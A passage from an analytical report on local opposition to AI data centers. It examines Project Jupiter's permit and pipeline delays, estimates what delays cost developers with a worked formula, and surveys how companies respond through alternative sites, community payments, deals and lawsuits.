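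Robin, who runs infrastructure planning for Oracle's cloud business, presented the change as a response to the community and a sign that "we're listening." Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the turbines could not get through permitting in time. Oracle had a reason to prefer the first explanation, but both could be true. Local pollution was one of the residents' main complaints, and it also kept the permits so close to the legal threshold. The switch solved that problem but required a new application, which was filed more than five months after the first.

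The switch from turbines to fuel cells did much less to reduce greenhouse gases. KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026) reports that the fuel cells could emit more greenhouse gases each year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined. News From The States described the turbines the same way, so residents who objected because of the climate had little reason to stop.

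The department first set the new hearing for October 19 and later brought it forward to September 14. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the case at the request of New Energy Economy, a clean energy group, which argued that the hearing was premature because the gas pipeline did not yet have its own approvals. The court also suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*).

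Yucca asked the court to let lawyers at least submit their filings, since the department had to decide by November 23. The justices refused on September 1 (KANW, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). Mariel Nanasi, the director of New Energy Economy, argued that the developers had created the emergency themselves by building before they had the necessary approvals.

On September 17 the court unanimously lifted the pause and rejected the group's challenge (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). Although the pause had lasted only a few weeks, the hearing moved back 12 weeks, to December 7. That was seven weeks later than the date the department had first chosen and two weeks after its earlier deadline for a decision.

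### Project Jupiter: the gas pipeline

The fuel cells need gas, and the site had no pipeline big enough to supply them. In September 2025, Green Chile Ventures, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think is probably an Oracle subsidiary, signed an agreement for Transwestern Pipeline to deliver up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, starting on August 15, 2026. The pipeline would be less than 18 miles long and cost about $60 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the campus.

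On January 29, 2026, Transwestern applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, through an expedited process meant for routine projects. Under that process, a pipeline company can build without a case-by-case decision if it meets standard conditions and no protest remains unresolved after a fixed period. Starting deliveries in August left less than seven months for approval and construction.

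The first obstacle came on March 20, when the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. An elected commissioner runs the office, so public anger may have affected the decision, but a landowner's refusal isn't in itself evidence of organized opposition.

FERC's own staff filed a protest on April 13 because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would leave historic properties unaffected (FERC, *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment*, 2026). Transwestern missed the May 13 deadline to provide one. Its request for more time failed, and the application automatically moved to full federal review. FERC then asked for an analysis of routes that avoided state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no workable alternative existed.

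Environmental groups had been asking for the same full review. According to Rio Grande Sierra Club's *Green Chile Pipeline Triggers Protest*, they argued that Transwestern was misusing a process intended for minor projects and repairs. The recorded reason for the full review is a missing document that the company was responsible for supplying. But the groups' objections might have forced a full review even if the historic finding had arrived, because a project can use the expedited process only if no protest remains unresolved.

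Other parts of government were trying to speed up the pipeline. The federal Bureau of Land Management expedited its review in May, according to Construction Owners' *BLM Expedites Green Chile Pipeline Review* (2026). In its July 24 notice, FERC planned an environmental assessment by September 4 and set a December 3 deadline for other agencies' decisions, but gave no date for its own final decision. In October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged the environmental review, according to Bowling's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026).

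An objection to either approval could also slow the other. New Energy Economy wanted the air permit to wait for the pipeline, while News From The States had reported that the pipeline depended on the air permits.

### When Jupiter might open, and what is holding it up

Oracle told investors on June 10 that it expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that the campus would first have power in 2029, at least 18 months later than Oracle's delivery date. An earlier public schedule had operations starting at the end of 2026.

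Events since June make Oracle's date look very hard to meet. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported that construction of the on-site power system had not begun by mid-October. In early November the developers and the state asked to postpone the December hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that this was the first time the developers had sought a later date for the air permit, and that the completed buildings still had no power. To deliver by June 2027, the developers would need the air permit, federal approval and a route for the pipeline, and would then have to build the pipeline and the power system.

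The 2029 estimate may be too pessimistic. SemiAnalysis published it before FERC had set a schedule, and Transwestern's original contract implies that the company can build a pipeline of this length in well under a year. The state's refusal to grant a right-of-way may not be final. A company with a FERC certificate can take land by eminent domain if it pays compensation, and the US Supreme Court ruled in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that this can include state-owned land. First power in 2028 seems plausible if FERC approves the pipeline, but lawsuits could easily delay it.

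Oracle told county commissioners in September that it could look for a grid provider if the air permit failed (Willis, 2026, *Oracle says Project Jupiter could turn to grid power*). Switching to the grid could require another county review, which would give residents another local decision to fight. It would probably also be slow, because the current plan's grid connection is only a small substation for the office building, equipment testing and limited backup, and a utility would have to supply far more power to run the campus.

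Knuhtsen and colleagues write that organized opposition slowed the project at every step. The evidence for this is good for the air permit and weaker for the pipeline. Opponents helped bring about the hearing, and their court case delayed it by seven to 12 weeks. They did not cause the other problems, which were the proposal of limits just below the legal threshold, the failure to secure turbines and the omission of the historic preservation finding. How much they influenced the Land Office is unclear.

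These delays can't be added together, because several ran at the same time. The fuel cells need gas, so if the pipeline opens in 2028, an air permit granted a few months earlier in 2026 would have brought the project's opening forward by little or nothing, unless the developers had used the time to find another source of power. The permit delay is the one opponents most clearly caused, but it may not have set the project back so far. That could change if FERC approves the pipeline while the air permit is still held up in hearings or court.

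Most of Jupiter's delay therefore seems to come from gas supply and from an application strategy with no margin for error. Opposition made that strategy riskier because thousands of commenters, several environmental groups and eventually the attorney general examined the developer's filings. A developer with little public attention might have had more success with a fast-track pipeline and two permits just under the limit.

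### When opposition works

Natelli left Wake County before getting zoning approval, the stage at which local officials have the most control. In New Mexico, the county had already agreed to the project, and construction of the buildings continued while opponents contested permits and went to court. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the same pattern holds nationally, with local opposition often stopping speculative plans that still need rezoning but rarely stopping a well-financed project already under way. SemiAnalysis sells a forecast that leaves out most early-stage projects, so it has an interest in treating their loss as unimportant, but the Wake County and New Mexico cases fit the claim.

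An early refusal may not be enough to stop a project. In Saline, the board used its strongest power early, but the project went ahead because the developer had a customer and money for a lawsuit, and state law made the refusal vulnerable. Developers can also lose at a late stage. The Digital Gateway in Virginia lost its zoning approval after years of litigation, though it was not as far along as Jupiter, which had finished buildings.

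Project Jarvis adds little to this comparison because we can't tell from its announced value how close it was to being built. The four cases were chosen because they ended in different ways, so although two of the projects stopped, we can't estimate from them how often residents succeed.

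## What does a delay cost the company?

The cost of a delay depends mostly on how much the company has already spent and whether it can use its chips somewhere else in the meantime. Natelli had probably spent little beyond land and planning when it left Wake County, whereas the companies behind Project Jupiter had finished buildings they could not power.

### What a company loses and what it saves

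A developer's early spending on land options, studies and lawyers is small by the industry's standards. Texas law, for example, now sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for studying a large power user's grid connection, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A delay wastes less of this money than a refusal, which wastes nearly all of it, but the developer may have to pay the landowner to extend the option and pay its lawyers for another year.

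Once construction starts, interest matters more, because lenders and shareholders want a return whether or not the data center is open. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrows heavily to buy them. The newest loans described in CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) carried interest rates 4 to 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate that was then about 4%, so CoreWeave was paying roughly 8% a year on them. Hyperscalers borrow more cheaply. Alphabet (2026) listed notes from May 2026 with interest rates of 5% or less. But shareholders also fund these companies, and they expect a higher return than bondholders do.

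Equipment makers often want money up front. Knuhtsen and colleagues had heard that buyers of on-site power systems now typically prepay 10% to 15% to hold a place in the queue. The consultancy CRA (2025) uses a figure of about $2,000 per kilowatt for generating capacity. At that price, a 250 MW on-site system would cost $500 million and the deposit would be $50 million to $75 million. A buyer that drops out may lose its deposit, depending on its contract. The manufacturer loses little, because it can give the slot to the next buyer. But Knuhtsen and colleagues found that nearly all of the projects that residents stopped had ordered no equipment.

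Chips lose value while construction is delayed, because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. It is unclear how fast. CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 that one customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, at a price within 5% of the original. CoreWeave has an interest in saying its chips hold their value, but a customer did agree to pay that price. When computing power is scarce, an old chip can earn almost as much as it did when it was new.

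A late data center also brings in no revenue. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in July 2026 that demand still far exceeded supply, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's earnings call. Under those conditions, a shortage of capacity usually reduces sales, though some sales may only be delayed if customers are willing to wait. Other customers may leave or claim a penalty, and the companies rarely publish those contract terms.

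The company also saves money during a delay. It doesn't pay for the site's electricity, and it can put off buying whatever it hasn't yet ordered. Hood said that most of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes on short-lived assets such as chips, and that it could slow these purchases if demand weakened. Chips bought a year later may also be better for the same price.

### Adding up the parts

It would be a mistake to add all the lost revenue to the interest and the ageing of the chips. The revenue would have paid for both, so the sum would count the same money twice. The formula below avoids this by counting only the profit that would have been left after all costs:

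C = W + I + D + A + M + P − S

- C is the total cost of the delay to the company.
- W is early spending that the delay wastes, such as an expired land option.
- I is interest on money already spent. It equals r × K × t, where r is the yearly cost of capital, K is the amount spent so far and t is the length of the delay in years.
- D is any equipment deposit that the company forfeits.
- A is the value that chips lose while they wait. It equals H × t ÷ L, where H is the price of the chips the company has bought and L is their useful life in years.
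- M is lost profit. It equals q × t × (R − T), where R is the project's yearly revenue, T is its full yearly cost (including interest and the wearing out of chips and buildings), and q is the share of the profit that the company never makes up.
- P is any penalty owed to customers.
- S is the saving from buying chips later. It equals s × U × t, where U is the price of the chips the company has not yet bought and s is the yearly discount it gets by waiting.

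Postponed spending needs no term of its own. The company pays interest only on what it has spent, so I leaves out the rest.

### A 250 MW project that opens a year late

The best recent comparison for a project's total cost is a campus in Denton, Texas, that supplies CoreWeave. *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers by satellite, puts the campus at 262 MW and $9.9 billion. That is about $38 million per MW, or $9.4 billion for 250 MW. Epoch AI's estimates for earlier stages of the campus give nearly the same cost per MW, so the group is probably using a standard rate rather than figures from the companies' accounts.

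CRA estimates the capital cost of a hyperscale data center at about $12 million per MW. This is less than a third of Epoch AI's figure, so it presumably leaves out the chips, as announced values often do. On that basis, the land, building and power equipment for 250 MW cost $3.0 billion. The other $6.4 billion, or 68% of Epoch AI's total, is for chips and the network that connects them.

The example uses an 8% cost of capital, close to what CoreWeave pays, and an assumed chip life of five years. Epoch AI also tests lifetimes of three and seven years in its model of a typical hyperscaler's data center.

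CoreWeave's accounts give a rough estimate of the revenue at stake. In the third quarter of 2025, the company had $1.4 billion in revenue while its active power grew from about 470 MW to 590 MW. That is $2.6 million per MW for the quarter, or about $10.6 million a year. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* uses higher quarterly rates of $3.5 million per MW for hyperscalers and $5 million for companies that rent out chips. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, bases these rates on about 916 chips per MW, at $3 to $6 per chip per hour. But renting out that many chips around the clock would bring in $6 million to $12 million a quarter, so SynMax must have applied a large discount that it doesn't explain. CoreWeave's figure is safer because it is based on what customers paid.

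In Epoch AI's model, the full yearly cost is $8.5 million per MW. Subtracting this from CoreWeave's revenue leaves a profit of about $2.1 million per MW, or $0.5 billion a year for the project. Many companies would earn less. CoreWeave's adjusted operating income that quarter was $217 million, less than its $311 million interest bill.

Developers seldom publish their early spending, so the figure here is an assumption. Natelli planned its 250 MW campus on about 190 acres. At $120,000 an acre, the highest offer in Brown County, the land would cost about $23 million. If an option to buy it costs a tenth of that, and the developer spends $10 million on studies, design and lawyers, early spending totals about $12 million. The example counts all of it as lost, as if the developer had to start again on another site.

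The example also assumes that the company forfeits no deposits and pays no penalties, and that waiting a year saves it between 0% and 5% on any chips it has yet to buy. The saving is zero if the price of renting computing power falls as fast as the price of the chips.

| Part of the cost, in billions of dollars | Rezoning stage, with only a land option | Building up and chips bought |
|---|---|---|
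| W: wasted early spending | 0.01 | 0 |
| I: interest | Under 0.01 | 0.8 |
| D: forfeited deposits | 0 | 0 |
| A: ageing of chips | 0 | 0 to 1.3 |
| M: lost profit | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| P: penalties | 0 | 0 |
| S: saving on chips bought later | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| C: total cost | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 2.6 |

At the rezoning stage, the company is certain to lose only about $13 million, or 0.14% of the cost of the finished project. Any further loss or gain depends on what happens later. The delay could cost $0.5 billion if the project would have earned a good profit and the company never makes up the lost year. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data center, and a profit of $0.5 billion four years from now is worth about $0.4 billion today at an 8% discount rate. The company could even gain from the delay if chips get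 cheaper and its customer waits.

A developer that only rents out the building has less profit at stake. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, a blog analysis of public leases by occamedge, estimates that developers have about $150 million of contracted revenue at risk per GW per month of delay. A twelve-month delay to 250 MW would therefore put $450 million at risk, or $570 million at SynMax's rate for landlords. But the developer also hasn't yet spent $3.0 billion on the building. Owning it would cost about $390 million a year, using Epoch AI's method for spreading a building's cost over its life. The developer therefore loses at most $60 million to $180 million in profit, before subtracting running costs.

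The same delay costs at least $0.8 billion in interest if it comes after the building is finished and the chips are bought, about 60 times the certain loss at the rezoning stage. This low estimate assumes the customer waits and then pays for the full term of its contract, so the age of the chips matters only when the contract ends. The high estimate assumes the chips lose a fifth of their value and the company permanently loses a year's profit.

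Revenue provides a check on the high end. In a year, the project would have brought in about $2.6 billion and used about $0.15 billion of electricity, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about power use and prices. The company would lose the revenue but avoid the power bill, for a net loss of roughly $2.5 billion, almost the same as the total in the table. Changing the chips' lifetime affects the total surprisingly little. If they last only three years, they lose more value during the delay, but the company gives up no profit because the project would have made a loss. The high end is $2.3 billion for chips that last three years and $2.6 billion for chips that last seven.

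A company with several sites can avoid most of this cost. If it can install the chips it ordered for the delayed building in another one, it pays interest only on the $3.0 billion it spent on the empty building, or $0.24 billion for the year. A delay costs the most when the chips have already arrived and the company has no other building with enough power for them.

### What the companies tell investors

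Microsoft first warned investors about local opposition in October 2025. The company said community opposition, local moratoriums and "hyper-local dissent" might slow its building plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Warns Investors About Local Opposition to Data Centers* (2025).

By July 2026, the warning had become longer. In its annual report for the fiscal year that had just ended, Microsoft cited "state and local moratoriums" and "increasingly coordinated opposition" across jurisdictions, involving elected officials and advocacy groups. It said that failing to deal with such problems could delay projects, restrict where it can build, or raise its costs. Microsoft didn't mention a particular project or an amount of money in discussing this risk, though elsewhere in its list of risks it said that US authorities want another $28.9 billion in a tax dispute.

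Microsoft's warning about local opposition shows that the company takes it seriously, but the warning isn't evidence of a loss. Lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out. Opposition is also only part of a long passage about land, electricity, permits, labor and equipment.

Alphabet added warnings to its risk factors in July 2026 about its borrowing and about its guarantees for other companies' data centers, but none about local opposition. It may still consider opposition a risk, because the update covers only important changes since its last annual report. Oracle warns investors that moratoriums could hinder its expansion or stop planned projects.

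None of these warnings includes a dollar figure. Martindale and Lichtenberg both wrote about what opposition costs the hyperscalers, but neither quotes a loss from Amazon, Meta or any other hyperscaler. No hyperscaler appears to have publicly attributed a specific loss to local opposition.

That doesn't prove the losses are zero. Microsoft spent almost $35 billion on capital expenditure in a single quarter of 2025, so it could lose tens of millions of dollars on an abandoned site without having to tell investors. A loss of several billion dollars would be much harder to leave undisclosed.

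### Denton: a delay with a measured cost

CoreWeave is the clearest example of a company that quantified a delay. Core Scientific was converting a former bitcoin mine in Denton into a data center of about 260 MW. CoreWeave would lease the site, install chips and rent them to OpenAI. Core Scientific had told investors that it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025 across Denton and the other sites CoreWeave had leased from it. According to Epoch AI, Denton had only 67 MW running by then and did not reach 262 MW until mid-2026.

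Causes other than local opposition delayed CoreWeave and Core Scientific's data center in Texas. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says heavy rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the project by about 60 days. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that Core Scientific had to redesign the site for Nvidia's newer chips, and they suspect that a transformer exploded. A decision to expand the campus by 70 MW also complicated its permits. Neither account mentions objections from residents.

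In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year from between $5.15 billion and $5.35 billion to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion (Fortune, 2025). The midpoint fell by $150 million, or about 3%. At CoreWeave's average revenue per megawatt, 57 MW, about a fifth of the finished Denton campus, would earn that much in three months.

CoreWeave's customer agreed to later start and end dates, which kept the total value of the contract the same. CoreWeave therefore expected to receive the $150 million in revenue later rather than lose it. Its real loss was closer to the interest on the equipment it couldn't use.

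CoreWeave's "construction in progress", meaning infrastructure not yet in service, grew by $2.8 billion in the third quarter to $6.9 billion. Its finance chief described the growth as a direct result of the late delivery. At 8% a year, holding $2.8 billion of idle equipment costs $56 million a quarter, or about $110 million over six months. Some of the equipment might have been idle anyway, because CoreWeave was growing so fast.

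CoreWeave also cut its 2025 capital expenditure forecast to between $12 billion and $14 billion. The company doesn't count equipment as capital expenditure until it enters service, so most of the cut would be recorded as construction in progress rather than saved. It expected to record nearly all of the remaining spending in the first quarter of 2026.

The delay was too short to do much damage. By mid-January 2026, CoreWeave had more than 16,000 chips running in Denton, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* shows that the company also reached its lowered target of 850 MW of active power across all its sites.

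The formula's low estimate for a campus this size is about $0.4 billion for six months, nearly four times the interest on the idle equipment. The actual cost was lower because Denton opened in stages, CoreWeave probably hadn't bought all the chips when the delay began, and Core Scientific rather than CoreWeave had to pay for the unfinished buildings. The worked example is therefore better read as the cost of a bad delay than of a typical one.

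### Does opposition cost hyperscalers billions?

When residents stop a project early, the developer loses a tiny fraction of its announced value. The 20 cancellations that Heatmap Pro counted in the first quarter of 2026 averaged 175 MW. If developers had spent $12 million on each project, they lost $240 million in total, or about 0.6% of the announced $41.7 billion. At the same rate, developers would have lost about $1.5 billion on the $260 billion of cancellations that Heatmap reported by October. Both estimates depend on the $12 million assumption. Much of the loss would fall on independent developers rather than hyperscalers.

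Delays late in a project could add more. At $12 million per MW and 8% interest, every GW of finished but idle buildings costs about $18 million a week. But it is hard to find a late delay that opposition clearly caused. The most obvious candidate is Project Jupiter, where opponents' court case set the air permit hearing back by seven to 12 weeks. The campus had no gas pipeline and could not have opened in those weeks anyway, so the delay probably cost less than the $130 million to $220 million per GW that the weekly figure implies.

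SynMax expects delays to cost publicly traded companies more than $3 billion in earnings by the end of 2027. That is a rough upper limit on the cost of opposition to the companies it covers, because the estimate includes delays from every cause and is based on revenue per MW, so the effect on profits should be smaller. At SynMax's rate for hyperscalers, about 860 MW would bring in $3 billion over one quarter. SynMax expects most of the effect late in 2027, after a period in which several projects run ahead of schedule. If all delays together cost a little over $3 billion by then, opposition alone is unlikely to have cost these companies billions by April 2026.

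Lichtenberg puts a much larger amount at stake, the $379 billion of leases that the three largest hyperscalers have signed but that have yet to begin. The hyperscalers are counting on developers to finish particular sites on time. But a tenant usually starts paying rent when it gets the building, so a delay postpones its costs as well as its revenue. The $379 billion therefore shows how much the hyperscalers depend on other companies' construction schedules, rather than how much they could lose.

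The evidence therefore doesn't support Martindale's headline as a statement about losses. Opposition has affected projects with announced values of well over $100 billion, and it may have postponed billions of dollars in revenue. The hyperscalers' actual losses by April 2026 were more likely in the hundreds of millions, not counting anything they spent on finding other sites or winning over residents. A single dispute could change that if it left a 1 GW campus finished, full of chips and without power for a year, which would cost $3 billion to $10 billion according to the formula.

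## How do companies get round opposition, and what do they pay for it?

Companies try to have another site ready before they need it, because a late delay costs much more than an early refusal. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, hyperscalers and experienced developers routinely hold land in several places at once and drop more of these sites than appear in the news.

Spare sites are cheap. At the $12 million assumed earlier for a land option and early studies, three spares for a 250 MW campus would cost $36 million, or 0.4% of the cost of building and equipping it. But a spare site helps only if it has power, and the wait for a grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A company with plenty of land but only one good connection still needs the council's approval at that site.

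### Moving the project

Developers increasingly withdraw an application before the vote, because opponents in other counties could cite a public rejection. They then apply somewhere friendlier or come back with a different design. Moving worked for Tract near Phoenix, but Provident Realty Advisors met the same resistance when it moved to another Indiana town.

Some developers choose land outside city limits, where fewer bodies have to approve a project. The San Marcos council refused a 200 MW campus, but in April 2026 the county approved a planned 1.2 GW site in the same area for a developer called Cloudburst. Texas counties have very little zoning power, so opponents had less chance of a veto. Cloudburst is still likely to be late. It had promised its first 50 MW by the end of 2026, but in June Knuhtsen and colleagues found from satellite images that work on the building's shell had not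 begun.

Old industrial land often has suitable zoning and heavy power lines, and building on it doesn't displace farms, but in some places it is very expensive. Fairfax County's *Sale of County-Owned Land at 3721 Stonecroft Boulevard* describes an agreement to sell 41.7 acres in an industrial area near Dulles Airport to a data center developer for $166.8 million. That is $4 million an acre, more than 30 times the highest offer in Brown County, Wisconsin. Most of the difference probably reflects demand for land in Northern Virginia rather than the price of avoiding opposition. Still, the sale will help the county pay for new police training facilities, which gives officials a reason to want the project.

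Building on industrial land avoids the objection about lost farmland, but it doesn't reduce a data center's electricity use or guarantee approval without opposition. After developers proposed a 100 MW data center on the site of a former steelworks in Gibraltar, Michigan, the city passed a moratorium and the developers sued (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*).

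Suitable zoning doesn't guarantee that a data center can get water. In April 2026 the water and sewer authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped connecting new data centers for 12 months, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*. The city had already paused zoning approvals, but the authority's decision also ruled out water connections for properly zoned sites elsewhere in its area during those months.

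Companies could also build abroad, but no hyperscaler appears to have publicly moved an American project overseas because residents objected. Europe isn't an easy alternative, since sites with a grid connection are scarce there too.

### Paying for power

If a data center has on-site power, residents have less reason to fear paying for new lines. At CRA's price, generators for a 250 MW campus would add about $500 million, or 5%, to the project's cost, and more if the company needs reserve units.

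The generators create a new dispute, though, because they need an air permit and usually a gas supply. Project Jupiter still had neither in November 2026, even after changing its power source. On-site power is a reasonable response to a slow utility but a much weaker response to opposition, because it replaces an argument about bills with one about air quality and gives opponents a state hearing where they can make it.

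Other companies stay on the grid and pay more of its costs. Meta has agreed to pay for building and running a power plant that the utility Entergy will dedicate to Meta's data center, and Oracle is paying for battery storage in Michigan. Microsoft pledged in early 2026 to pay more for its electricity. The White House has also pressed technology companies to promise to cover the extra grid costs of AI, under what it calls a Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

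Companies can afford to pay for the transmission projects. Those that the Union of Concerned Scientists identified in the PJM region cost about $33 million each on average, less than half a percent of the cost of a 250 MW AI campus. Convincing residents that the company will pay is harder, because utilities and regulators decide how to divide the costs, and a company's voluntary pledge doesn't bind them.

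A bill in New Jersey would make part of the promise enforceable. It would require data centers of 100 MW or more to commit, for at least ten years, to at least 85% of the electricity service they request. A company that asked for 250 MW would have to commit to about 212 MW, even if its plans changed. Other customers would then be less likely to pay for lines that nobody uses.

### Paying the community

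Some companies pay for things that a town would otherwise have to buy. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse utility and leased it to the city for $10 a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite this as an example of long-term spending that keeps local relations good from one application to the next. That seems plausible, but Microsoft has had data centers in Quincy since the 2000s, so the case doesn't show what $31 million would achieve in a town where the company is new.

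In October 2026 Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years to communities that host its data centers. The money will fund free community college degrees, trades training and energy-efficiency upgrades to schools and homes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns, decries 'myths'*. The pledge averages a little over $200 million a year across all the communities, about 2% of the cost of one 250 MW AI campus.

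Amazon also promised that its data centers would not raise local electricity bills, that it would publish its energy and water use every year, and that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with government agencies. Microsoft had stopped using them in March. Companies lose very little by ending these agreements, and doing so addresses a complaint that residents make almost everywhere. The promise on bills is harder to check, because electricity prices rise for many reasons. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, blames rising rates mainly on old and neglected grids.

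Garman (2026) also writes in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* that Amazon's average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 42 households. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), reports in a fact sheet that it withdrew 996 million liters in Northern Virginia in 2025, or roughly 720,000 gallons a day. The company aims to return more water to communities than it uses by 2030. Neither an average nor a companywide target shows how much one building will take from a dry town's supply in summer, which residents would want to know.

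It is too early to know whether the $1 billion will speed up any approvals. Less than three weeks after announcing it, Amazon gave up a large project in Loudoun County, Virginia, where it has invested more than $63 billion since 2011.

### Amazon's deal in Loudoun County

Loudoun County has about 233 data centers, which brought in roughly $1.2 billion in property taxes in fiscal 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan*). But the county had spent 20 years trying to keep them off George Washington University's campus in Ashburn, according to its economic development director, Buddy Rizer. In WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW*, Rizer said he spent four or five months trying to get a meeting with the university about rumors of a sale. The university then announced that it had sold the campus, without naming the buyer.

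The student newspaper revealed that Amazon had paid $427 million. Amazon's new promise on secrecy would not have applied to the sale, because it covers only government agencies and the seller was a private university.

In late July Amazon filed plans for four data center buildings and sought by-right approval, which is granted to projects that meet existing zoning rules (JoJack, *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition*, 2026). Juli Briskman, a county supervisor, had argued that a 2023 zoning change required a special exception (CommercialSearch, *Amazon Pays $427M for Northern Virginia Campus*). The county board was also getting stricter with other developers. In September it considered a proposal that would have stopped 23 data center projects, but it delayed the vote (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*, 2026).

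On October 20 the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, announced an agreement alongside an Amazon executive. Amazon would withdraw its plans and give up any legal action to build data centers there. It would give the county 25 acres, with a stated market value of about $65 million, for an arts center and an indoor sports facility, and pay $5 million into a housing fund. Amazon also committed to rezoning the rest of the campus to a district that allows housing and other uses but bars data centers, even by special exception, according to Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026). Randall expected the rezoning to take about a year, even on a fast track.

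Of the $70 million reported for the deal, $5 million is cash and the rest is land. Amazon still owns about 97 of the 122 acres, so it did not lose the $427 million.

Its real loss depends on what that land is worth without data centers. If the remaining land is still worth the $3.5 million an acre Amazon paid, the company lost about $90 million, the price of the 25 acres it donated. If the rest is worth only $2.6 million an acre, the value given for the donated part, the loss is about $180 million. Both figures are before any tax deduction for the gift, and both are many times the $12 million assumed for an early refusal. Amazon lost so much more because it bought the land outright before it had permission to build.

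The agreement ended the dispute quickly and without a lawsuit, but Amazon got no data center. The four Ashburn buildings would have had more than 800,000 square feet. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) describes a project in Trenton, Ohio, with nearly a million square feet and a planned demand of 250 MW. At that density, the Ashburn buildings would have used about 200 MW.

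### Lawsuits and campaigns

By August 2026, developers had begun to sue over bans and moratoriums. Their claims included officials exceeding their authority and violations of due process and equal protection (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*). Most bans still go unchallenged. In New Jersey, more than 25 municipalities had banned data centers by August, but only two faced lawsuits (Hayes 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*).

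Developers have a better case once they have permits and have started building. Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers, and the real estate company Prologis says the city then approved its plans. In November 2026 about 80% of voters backed a charter amendment banning data centers above 25 MW, a tenth of the project's planned demand. Prologis sued nine days later, arguing that it has a vested right to finish because it spent heavily after receiving valid permits and has already built a substantial part of the project. Giella reports that the project has been linked to Amazon's cloud business, so a hyperscaler may have an interest in the result.

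A developer that has only applied for permission may struggle to show that it has lost anything the law protects. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can sue again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

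In DeKalb County, Georgia, a company is suing for $30 million, claiming that officials promised it could build a data center on land it owns and then issued a moratorium (WSB-TV, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*, 2026). This is one of the few cases where a developer has publicly put a dollar figure on a moratorium, although companies have every reason to ask for more than they lost.

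A lawsuit meant to prevent delay can also cause it. Saline Township settled within weeks, but a town that can afford to fight may take much longer. Interest on 250 MW of finished but idle buildings would be about $4.5 million a week, which could easily exceed the legal fees. Even so, more companies are willing to sue. On December 4, six weeks after Amazon gave up its right to sue Loudoun County, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) reported that two others had sued.

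The industry is also trying to change public opinion. Garman said other countries were reportedly spreading misinformation to slow American construction, a claim the Trump administration has also made. Hürriyet Daily News reported that disinformation researchers and fact-checkers say this overstates foreign influence on a movement with local supporters in nearly every state. Residents who came to a hearing about their own water supply may not like being told that a foreign government misled them.

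Voters have not been persuaded so far. In the November 2026 elections, they sided with limiting data centers on 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The places that held these votes may well have had stronger opposition than average, but 13 of the measures would have helped data centers, and voters rejected all of them.

Companies and trade groups also lobby state and federal officials. Their spending on this issue is hard to estimate because federal lobbying disclosures don't break down a company's spending by subject.

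### Does early engagement work?

Data Center Frontier argues that opposition is manageable for companies that involve communities early and are open about their plans for power and water. This is a trade publication's advice to its own industry, and the article doesn't compare projects that followed it with projects that didn't. Tract's second site in Arizona, where the company talked to officials first, offers some support. Other successes are probably easy to miss because unopposed projects rarely make the news.

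Officials can withdraw their support once residents object. Leaders in Andover Township, New Jersey, first moved to rezone an industrial property for a data center, then banned data centers after residents shouted at them in public meetings. Mayor Tom Walsh told Hayes that he had been "naive" about the reaction and that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness." The developer ended up suing the township committee.

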